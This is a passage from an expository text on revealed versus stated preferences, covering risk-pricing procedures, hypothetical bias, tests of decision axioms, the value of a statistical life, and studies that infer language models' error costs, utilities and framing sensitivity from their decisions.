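Her price determines whether she sells, but not how much she receives. If her price is too high, she misses some sales she would have liked, and if it is too low, she makes some she regrets. Naming $25 is never worse than naming another price and is sometimes better.

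The reward for accuracy is small, however. If Clara names $30, she loses money only when the draw is between $26 and $29, and her average loss across all draws is 10 cents. People also misunderstand the procedure. The economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (2014) gave people a card that the experimenters would buy back for $2, so its value was clear, and asked them to price it using this procedure. Fewer than one in five named roughly $2 on their first attempt. Many seem to have thought they would receive the price they named.

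#### Agents who break the independence axiom

The argument for naming $25 is made one draw at a time. It relies on the independence axiom, which here means that if Clara prefers $32 to the ticket, she also prefers a procedure that gives her $32 on that draw to one that leaves her with the ticket, whatever happens on the other draws. In 1987, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved that the procedure reliably reveals certainty equivalents only for agents who satisfy this axiom.

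Suppose that the weighting account of Clara's caution is right, with a weight of p² for a chance p. When she compares a sure price with the ticket alone, each dollar she might lose then counts three times as much as each dollar she might gain. But before the draw, she faces one large lottery that includes every possible price and both sides of the coin. Her result is uncertain whatever she does, so the coin adds less to the risk. If every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely and she names s, a dollar below s counts 2 − s/100 times as much as the average dollar above it. Her best price satisfies

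s × (2 − s/100) = 100 − s,

which gives s ≈ $38. Naming $38 instead of $25 raises the value of the whole procedure to her from $41.41 to $42.42.

An observer who took $38 for her certainty equivalent would think her much less cautious than she is. But she will name $25 if she considers each draw as though it were the only one, so the observer needs to know how she thinks about the procedure. Karni and Safra used their result to offer another explanation of preference reversals, which is that a person's preferences may be free of cycles but the prices she names may not be her certainty equivalents.

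#### Hypothetical questions

In most surveys, nobody draws a price or buys anything, and people tend to state higher values than they do when they have to pay. Researchers measure this tendency, called hypothetical bias, by asking some people what they would pay and making others actually pay. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) analysed 28 studies that used the same procedure for the real and hypothetical questions. The average ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.6, but the median was only 1.35, because a few studies with enormous ratios pulled up the average. An observer therefore can't correct a survey answer by dividing it by three.

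Richard Carson and Theodore Groves (2007) argue that the important question is whether a survey is consequential, meaning that respondents care about the result and think their answers might influence it. Suppose a town is considering a park that is worth £30 to one resident, and a survey asks whether she would pay £50 for it. Her best answer depends on what she thinks will happen after the survey.

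- If the town will build the park and tax every household £50 when a majority says yes, her answer matters only when it tips the balance. A yes would then cost her £20 more than the park is worth to her, so she should truthfully say no.
- If a charity will use the survey to decide whether to start collecting donations, she should say yes. The park may then go ahead, and she can give nothing when the charity asks.
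- If nobody will use the answers, yes and no are equally good for her, and economic theory makes no prediction.

The charity example also shows why actual payments can be a poor standard for judging hypothetical ones. When the charity actually asks for money, the resident has a reason to give less than £30 and let others pay. The promises therefore overstate what the park is worth to people by less than the gap between promised and actual donations.

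In 2014, Carson, Groves and List tested the theory by letting people vote on a public good and varying the chance that their vote would count. People voted similarly whenever that chance was above zero, and differently when their vote could have no effect. This suggests that people can answer a survey honestly even if it has only a small influence on policy, provided that it offers a single yes-or-no choice with a payment they can't avoid, and they believe someone will act on the result. Researchers can tell people the chance in an experiment, but in an ordinary survey they usually have to ask respondents whether they think anyone will take notice.

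### How people describe themselves

A question about selling one ticket is about a specific choice, but "Are you generally willing to take risks?" covers a person's whole life and leaves her to decide what counts as a risk and whom to compare herself with. A mountaineer who thinks her climbs are safe may sincerely call herself cautious. Choices with real money might therefore seem a better guide to a person's attitude to risk.

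Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking. Some asked people to describe themselves, some asked how often they did risky things, and the rest were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. People who described themselves as risk-takers tended to report more risky behaviour. A single general factor, a statistical summary of what different measures have in common, accounted for much of this agreement but very little of what people did in the tasks. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their self-descriptions had changed much less than their behaviour in the tasks.

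A much larger analysis supports these findings. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from 57 samples totaling 579,114 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability (the share of the differences between people that isn't random error) and how closely the measures agreed with one another.

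| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Willingness to take risks in general | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Alcoholic drinks in the past seven days | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Task | Share of risky choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation between measures of different kinds was about 0.1 or less. At 0.1, how people describe themselves accounts for only 1% of the differences in how they behave on a task.

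Noise in the tasks can't fully explain the weak correlation. If a self-description and a task measured the same trait, with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, random error would reduce their correlation to √(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39, about four times the observed figure. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether the two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life.

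The measures therefore seem to capture partly different things. The tasks were all about money, while the self-descriptions also covered areas such as health, driving and leisure. Reports of behaviour depend on addiction and on opportunity, since someone without a car can't drive recklessly. These influences may explain why reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91 and reports of unethical behaviour only 0.18. Tasks may also measure how well people handle numbers.

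Self-descriptions are more stable, but this doesn't show that they are closer to people's values. Someone who thinks of herself as bold may say so every year without ever acting boldly. Task results can also be stable but uninformative. In the balloon task, players earn money with each pump of a virtual balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task*, which covers 220 studies and 51,932 participants, reports a correlation of 0.54 between people's results on two occasions. But groups that researchers expected to differ in risk-taking differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

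An observer who wants to know what price Clara will accept for a ticket should ask her about the ticket or watch her sell similar ones. If he wants to know how she lives, her self-description is probably a better guide than one gambling task. But Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies have tested how well any of these measures predict real outcomes such as hospital visits or arrests.

Edelman proposes follow-up questions for people who say that a value guides them. Someone who claims to value being open with her friends should be able to describe recent occasions when she considered opening up, including some when she decided against it, and to say when other things matter more. To find out whether she values openness for its own sake, an observer can ask whether she would still want to be open if she could get the same benefits without it. If not, she values it only as a means to those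 benefits. Edelman reports that the signs he looks for almost always agree, but he gives no figures. He admits that the method favours people who are good at introspection and at putting things into words, and that answers are harder to verify than purchases.

### Which principles people accept

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais presented Savage with a pair of choices much like those in the Allais paradox. Savage chose the guaranteed fortune in the first and the smaller chance of a larger fortune in the second, a pattern that violated his own theory. Two years later, he explained in *The Foundations of Statistics* why he had changed his mind.

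Savage imagined each of Allais's two choices as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, so he set them aside. The same smaller choice remained in both cases, and in it he preferred the safer option. He therefore kept his first choice and reversed his second, writing that he had "corrected an error."

Savage's sure-thing principle required him to change one of his choices, but it didn't determine which one. He could have given up the guaranteed fortune instead. So his revision reveals something about how he valued the prizes as well as his commitment to the principle. But Savage had built a theory on the principle, which gave him a reason to defend it that most people don't have.

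#### Arguments for and against

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 students the same kind of choices and then showed each an argument against their choices. Students who had violated the principle read a defence of it, and the others read Allais's case for violating it. When they chose again, violations were still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

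Researchers in Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. The share who violated the principle was about 41% both before and after reading the arguments, but many people switched. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 complied after reading the case for it, and of the 87 who had complied, 33 violated it after reading the case against. An observer who had shown people only Savage's argument might have concluded that violations were mostly mistakes, while one who had shown them only Allais's might have concluded that compliance was often thoughtless.

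#### Letting people choose the principle first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid suggesting arguments to participants. They first showed 110 people, mainly students, six rules, illustrated with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. One rule was transitivity, which picks A over C for someone who has picked A over B and B over C. To detect people who would agree to anything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A in the same situation.

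Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite ones about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't predict following it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When someone's choices broke a rule she had accepted, the researchers showed her the rule next to those choices. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change neither.

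| Rule she had accepted | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Prefer better odds of more money | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
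| All six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the rule, because she has seen both the rule and what it implies. On this definition, nearly half of the violations were mistakes. Conflicts between a choice and a rule that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some participants may have wanted to keep both the rule and an exception to it, while others may have been tired of revising. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a difference that may reflect fatigue or chance.

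The rates differ so much between rules that the overall figure is a poor guide to any one of them. For independence, the axiom Savage and Allais disagreed about, people changed their choices in only about a third of conflicts. In a follow-up with 500 people online, 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite. But when people's choices conflicted with the rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whichever rule it was. Many of those who accepted the opposite rule had probably misunderstood it, since they tended to do worse on questions about the instructions. Still, if people revise their choices just as often to fit a rule that makes no sense, revising them to fit independence is weak evidence that they value independence.

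The online results also don't support the idea that careful thinkers tend to accept the independence axiom. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For people who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%.

The payment method raises another problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck paid each participant for one decision drawn at random. This gives her a good reason to answer truthfully only if her preference in one decision doesn't depend on what she might win in the others. That assumption is closely related, though not identical, to the axiom they were testing, and it resembles the one Karni and Safra showed the pricing procedure requires. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite evidence from a similar experiment that it holds.

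#### Later tests

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They asked whether people changed their choices to fit each standard rule more often than to fit its opposite. They found good evidence of this only for transitivity and for the rule about removing an unchosen option. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the rule about removing an option, though the effects were smaller. For some of the other rules, there may be too little data to show a difference. For example, one rule requires the same answer when a choice is repeated. People changed their choices to fit it in 79% of conflicts, but only seven conflicts involved its opposite.

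Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, a person who doesn't change her choices hasn't necessarily rejected the rule, because she may not have noticed that her choices conflict with it.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design because they suspected that it made the standard rules look too attractive. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones seem sensible by comparison. They also let everyone revise all their choices, including people who hadn't accepted a rule or hadn't broken it. And they used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair:

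| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries each give a 20% chance of €30. The first also gives a 42% chance of €9, and the second only a 38% chance, so anyone who prefers better odds of more money should take the first. But someone who takes the first may get nothing and learn that the second would have paid her €30. In a 1992 experiment with similar lotteries, 42% of 90 people chose the second one.

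Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up changing her choices and accepting the rule, and intentional if she kept her choices and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70% of the violations that fell into either group were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules they studied, but not for the rule about better odds. They did not test independence.

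These results need not contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, which excludes most of those who would reject it on principle. The other team chose lotteries in which regret gives people a motive for breaking the rules. An observer therefore can't take either team's percentage as the probability that Clara's violation was a mistake.

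#### Conviction or compliance

A person may change her choice because she has discovered that she cares about a principle, or because she thinks the experimenter expects it. Some evidence counts against the second explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral wording, and people changed their choices to fit the standard rules more than twice as often as to fit the opposite rules. In Osnabrück, 53% of those who read Savage's argument came to agree with it, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's. If people had only wanted to please the experimenter, the two arguments should have worked about equally well.

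But people can be sincerely persuaded without discovering what they valued all along. An argument can create a preference, and so can showing a person her choices next to a rule she has broken. If Clara changes her choice after hearing Savage's argument, the observer can show her Allais's argument as well. If she then changes back, he knows that she finds both arguments attractive but not which choice she wants. He can also offer her a new pair of lotteries a month later without mentioning any rule. If she follows the principle then, she has probably adopted it. If she breaks it again but withdraws the choice as soon as she notices, she may value the principle but often fail to follow it.

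Savage was commenting on his own choice, and he had considered both sides. An observer cannot use his change of mind to justify correcting someone else's choice on the same grounds, unless that person would also accept the correction.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and researchers have estimated what safety is worth to people from both their choices and their statements. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life:

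$1,000 / (1/10,000) = $10 million.

The $10 million value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. For someone who maximises expected utility, the figure is roughly the utility she would lose by dying divided by the utility of an extra dollar. A poor person may therefore have a lower figure than a rich one even though she wants to live just as much, because each extra dollar matters more to her.

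The US Department of Transportation set its value of a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used a central estimate of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which it adjusts for inflation and rising incomes. That estimate combines 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on asking people directly. Britain's Department for Transport has used a little over £2 million in recent years.

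The British figure goes back to a survey from the 1990s that included a standard gamble. In simplified form, the researchers asked people how much it was worth to them to avoid a non-fatal injury, and what risk of death they would accept to avoid it. If someone values avoiding the injury at £20,000 and would accept a 1% risk of death, death is 100 times as bad for her as the injury, which implies a figure of £2 million. But if she treats a 1% chance as though it were 3%, the injury is 3% as bad as death for her, and the figure should be about £670,000.

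#### Wages and surveys

Most wage studies estimate the value of a statistical life by comparing the pay of workers in dangerous and safe jobs. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman (2017) estimated it at $9.6 million for the United States, in 2015 dollars. Surveys usually produce lower figures. The OECD (2012) reviewed surveys from around the world and recommended a base value of $3 million for its member countries, in 2005 dollars. The difference is partly because many of the countries are poorer than the United States. But Ikuho Kochi, Bryan Hubbell and Randall Kramer (2006) also found a large gap in high-income countries, with averages of $9.6 million from wage studies and $2.8 million from surveys, in 2000 dollars.

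Hypothetical bias can't explain why the survey figures are lower than the wage figures, because it should make the survey figures too high. Either the surveys have some other fault that lowers their figures, or the wage figures are too high, or the two methods measure different people's values.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, argue that estimates from choices are not automatically better than estimates from statements. They point out that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, that the people in them are not typical, and that most people are bad at judging small changes in risk. Suppose a job pays $1,000 more per year than a safer one and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, so an observer infers a value of $10 million per life. Each of these problems can distort that figure considerably.

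- If the job is also noisy, and $400 of the extra pay compensates for the noise, the figure should be $6 million.
- If the workers believe that the extra risk is 2 in 10,000, they value a statistical life at only $5 million.
- If employers fill the job with the people who mind danger least, $1,000 is what the last person they hired required. Everyone who stayed away would have wanted more, so for them the figure is above $10 million.

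Surveys can avoid these problems by stating the risk, holding everything else constant and asking a representative group of people. But James Hammitt and John Graham (1999) found that the payments people state in such surveys typically rise much less than in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $300 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 should pay nearly four times as much to remove a risk of 4 in 10,000, because both sums are small compared with her income. If she offers only $400, dividing payment by risk gives $3 million for her first answer and $1 million for her second. The value an observer infers therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk in the question.

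Abdel Haq and colleagues wrote short biographies of imaginary people, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. From 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, they could estimate how much income a longer life was worth to respondents without asking anyone to imagine a small probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 risk. The choices still had no consequences, since nobody received the life they picked. Two people who saw the same pair of biographies agreed only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, but some must reflect real differences in what people want from life.

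The researchers also gave the same pairs to the language model GPT-5.4. Its answer predicted a person's choice better than another person's answer did, perhaps partly because the model's answers are less noisy than any one respondent's. The model's answers may be useful evidence of what most people prefer, but they don't show how much a longer life is worth to a particular person. Learning that still requires asking her, or finding a choice in which she gave up money for safety and knew how much safety she was getting.

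## Inferring the trade-offs of language models from their decisions

People increasingly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for help with medical, financial and legal decisions. A model's answers depend partly on how it weighs one kind of error against another, and its developers may never have chosen that weighting. An observer can try to infer it from the model's decisions, as he would with a doctor. With a model, unlike a doctor, he can also start a new conversation for every question, so that no answer influences the next.

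Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the whole procedure to medical diagnoses. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain illness. Separately, they gave the model the same description and asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then calculated what weight on each kind of error best explained the decisions. This is inverse decision theory with deferral as a third option, and the probabilities come from the agent instead of the observer.

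### Fitting the costs

Let p be the probability of illness that the model reports. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive (a false alarm), c_FN the cost of a false negative (a miss), and c_defer the cost of deferring. The expected costs are then

diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP

rule out: p × c_FN

defer: c_defer.

Suppose a false positive has a cost of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. An agent that always minimised expected cost would rule out the illness when its probability was below 0.5/4 = 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. An observer who saw only those two thresholds could infer the ratios between the costs. The lower threshold shows that the cost of deferring is an eighth that of a false negative, and the upper one shows that it is half that of a false positive, so a false negative must have four times the cost of a false positive.

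Models don't switch so cleanly, so Yamin and colleagues assume that the probability of each decision a follows a softmax formula:

P(a) = exp(−L(a)/β) / [exp(−L(diagnose)/β) + exp(−L(rule out)/β) + exp(−L(defer)/β)].

L(a) is the expected loss of decision a. The exponential gives decisions with lower expected loss a higher probability, and the denominator makes the three probabilities sum to 1. The number β sets how random the choices are. For a patient with p = 30%, the expected losses in the example are 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring. With β = 1, the agent defers 43% of the time, diagnoses 35% and rules out 21%. With β = 0.1, it defers 88% of the time.

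The costs are fitted to make the observed decisions as probable as possible. Only the ratios between these costs are meaningful, because doubling all three costs and β leaves every L(a)/β unchanged and so predicts the same choices. Yamin and colleagues set β to 1 and interpret only c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP. With β fixed, an agent with costs of 10, 40 and 5 makes the same trade-offs as one with costs of 1, 4 and 0.5, but chooses more consistently.

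### How well the fitted costs explain the decisions

In the study's four tasks, language models diagnosed structural heart disease from hospital records, diabetes from a US health survey, and fever and colic in children from probability models specified by clinicians. The study tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. Yamin and colleagues also asked each language model what the relative costs should be, for the illness in general and for particular patients.

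They scored each set of costs by how often the cheapest decision, given the probability, was the one the model had made.

| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient | Costs fitted to ordinary decisions | Fitted, model told its own estimate | Fitted, model told true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
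| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% | 91% |

The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of ordinary decisions, while the general self-reports matched only 24% to 58%. All the models tended to report that false negatives were much worse, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied.

The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. For the self-reports, the researchers told the model that it was helping to design a diagnostic system and asked what the costs "should be", so its answer is closer to a principle than to a prediction of its own choices. They also described deferral as sending the patient for further testing, whereas in the ordinary decision prompt they asked only whether the model could make a decision. A model might answer no to that because the evidence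 is inconclusive, without weighing the cost of more tests. The low match rates show that an observer can't use these self-reports to predict the decisions, but they are weaker evidence that the models misdescribe their own trade-offs.

In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, which makes the fitted costs less informative. Suppose a model defers on every patient whose probability is between 5% and 95%. The cost of deferring is then at most a twentieth of the cost of either error, but the ratio between the costs of the two errors could be anything. A high match rate can hide this uncertainty. On the diabetes task, the fitted costs matched 99% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its general self-report matched none. We would expect this if the model nearly always deferred and deferring was never the best choice under its stated costs.

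### Whether the reported probabilities guide the decisions

The fitted costs are only as reliable as the reported probabilities, since different beliefs combined with different costs can produce the same choices. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding a probability to the decision prompt, which in one version was the model's own estimate from the separate conversation. If the model had already been using that estimate, seeing it should not have changed its decisions. Instead, the models became more willing to decide rather than defer, and the implied cost of deferring rose substantially.

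The ordinary decisions may have depended on something other than the reported probability, in which case the fitted trade-off partly corrects for wrong beliefs. Alternatively, seeing a number may change how the model trades deferral against error. The decisions fit both explanations. In either case, the same model's implied trade-off for the same patients differed depending on whether the prompt contained a number, so an estimate from one format may not hold in the other.

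The researchers also checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could have distorted the inferred costs. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios for ordinary decisions by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed these ratios by less than 2%. Asking for the probability in a prompt that also specified costs made little difference to the implied ratios for most models, but it made a larger difference for Llama.

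Another check is whether the reported probability includes everything about the illness that affects the decision. If it does, then also knowing whether the patient was really ill shouldn't improve predictions of the decision. For three of the four models, the simple probability question did better on this check than the question that mentioned costs.

None of these checks would detect a consistent bias, such as a model always reporting half the risk it acts on. Averaging the reports wouldn't remove the bias, and the reports could still contain all the relevant information. The observer would infer the wrong trade-offs without noticing, as with the doctor who overestimated every patient's risk.

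### Telling a model which costs to use

A hospital might want to set the trade-off itself. Yamin and colleagues put specific costs in the prompt and fitted costs to the resulting decisions. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the requested values, but often fell short or overshot, and sometimes moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, defined as moving 80% to 120% of the way there. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, Llama to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 to move the wrong way.

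The researchers then tested whether the fitted costs could predict the benefit of such instructions. They calculated how much a model's decisions would improve, judged by the requested costs, if it adopted those costs and kept its reported beliefs. The predicted improvements had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual ones. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used the costs implied by the model's new decisions instead of the requested ones. This suggests that the predictions were wrong mainly because the models adopted costs other than the requested ones. The higher correlation is partly to be expected, though, because the implied costs come from the same decisions whose benefit they are used to predict.

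Correcting a model's beliefs had less predictable effects. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability, predictions that assumed only the model's beliefs would change had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also allowed for changes in how the model weighed errors. Giving a model better probabilities may therefore unintentionally change how it weighs errors too.

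### Utilities for described outcomes

A more widely discussed approach drops the decision task and asks models to compare outcomes directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed pairs of them to 18 open-source and five proprietary models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation. If outcome x has an average utility of μ_x and a variance of σ_x², the model picks x over y with probability

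Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

Choices between sure outcomes normally reveal only a ranking. This method infers the sizes of the gaps between utilities from how consistently the model chooses, which relies on an assumption about its errors. Lotteries provide a separate check. Mazeika and colleagues included them among the options and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities, for example when a party's election victory could mean a win for any of several candidates. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a preference cycle.

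Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then found the numbers of lives with equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that it may deny this preference when asked outright. Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 0.35 in b implies an exchange rate of two to one, and a gap of 1.15 implies ten to one. A modest but consistent tendency to pick one answer can therefore look like an extreme valuation.

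*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges the use of forced choices. When GPT-4o had to favour one country's people on a four-point scale, its answers produced a hierarchy of countries similar to the one in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it consistently valued all lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem across 24 models. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

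Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with deliberate typing errors, different option labels and reworded questions, and the utilities stayed much the same. But the models had to choose an option in every test, so these checks don't answer the criticism of forced choice. A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model is indifferent either, since it may have learned to give that answer to sensitive questions, and "depends" may only mean that it lacks information. Forced choices are better evidence than neutral answers about a program that must rank patients for a single hospital bed, but they are poor evidence about a program that is free to decline.

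Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect anything else a model does. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, and the utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, telling it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. Other language models judged the work without being told what was at stake. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons with work done for one it had ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance.

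The models could have done better, since responses written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 77% of comparisons with responses to the ordinary prompt. They also took the sponsor into account, because their work got worse when success would fund something harmful. An agent can prefer an outcome without working harder for it, particularly if it doubts that the sponsor exists, so the result doesn't show that the fitted rankings are meaningless. But an observer who knows only which outcomes a model picks from a list has little basis for predicting what it will work towards.

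### Stated principles and concrete cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that language models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations. It paired each of 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, with concrete cases, such as a self-driving car that can swerve to hit one person instead of five. The deviation is the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle across ten rewordings of the question and how often it followed the principle in the cases. A model that endorsed the principle nine times out of ten and followed it in half the cases would have a deviation of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

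The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reached the maximum of 1, so its choices always contradicted the principle it had stated. (The study also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet.)

Some of these deviations may not be inconsistencies. In another version of the car example, swerving kills two people instead of one. A model that swerves only when one person would die may have a threshold between one and two deaths, which is consistent with its yes to the general question. Gu and colleagues also asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then told the model that it was Peter and had to pick one of two women. The first answer is a belief about other people, so the second can't contradict it. In another test, the researchers asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, then made the models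 choose "he" or "she" for a nurse or an engineer. Without a neutral option, a model could follow its principle only by varying its answers.

### Stability in more recent models

We can treat a model's preferences as its own only if they stay the same when irrelevant details change. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested whether this holds for twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and a softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. Yamin and colleagues had to assume that this formula describes how costs affect decisions, but language models actually use it to pick the next word. Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the strength of an open model's preference for "A" over "B" directly from its scores.

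Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. All twelve avoided options that were worse in both respects, and their rankings rarely formed cycles. All were also averse to risk, but to different degrees. The fitted value of an investment with return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, was

μ − b × (σ² + μ²),

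where a larger b means more aversion to risk. The estimate of b was 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or an 8% return with one of 25%, GPT-4o should take the first and GPT-4o mini the second.

Irrelevant features still affected the scores. When both investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one label, and adding a third option that was clearly worse changed the odds between the other two. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. They found that the ranking of options was fairly stable but the strength of preference was not. This instability matters most when two options are nearly equally good, and an observer needs those cases to locate a threshold. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that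 reason first.

Wording can also change advice about the same risk. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described each chance as either a gain or a loss, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could recommend an action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". Changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

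However, only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no, and 98% of the changes involved "uncertain". The wording mostly affected whether a model committed to yes or no, and much less often which of the two it chose. This fits the finding that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama deferred less when they saw a probability, and it suggests that an implied penalty for deferral is especially likely to depend on the prompt. The instability is partly avoidable, since putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34% to 7% in a smaller test.

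The best evidence that fitted preferences capture something lasting about a model comes from predicting its choices in new situations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. They used the moves to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated each model's tendencies to plan only one step ahead, repeat earlier moves and choose at random, so that they wouldn't mistake these for values.

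Preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks didn't consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict moves in the others. An observer who wants to know how a model will share a resource should therefore watch it play a similar game before relying on its questionnaire answers.
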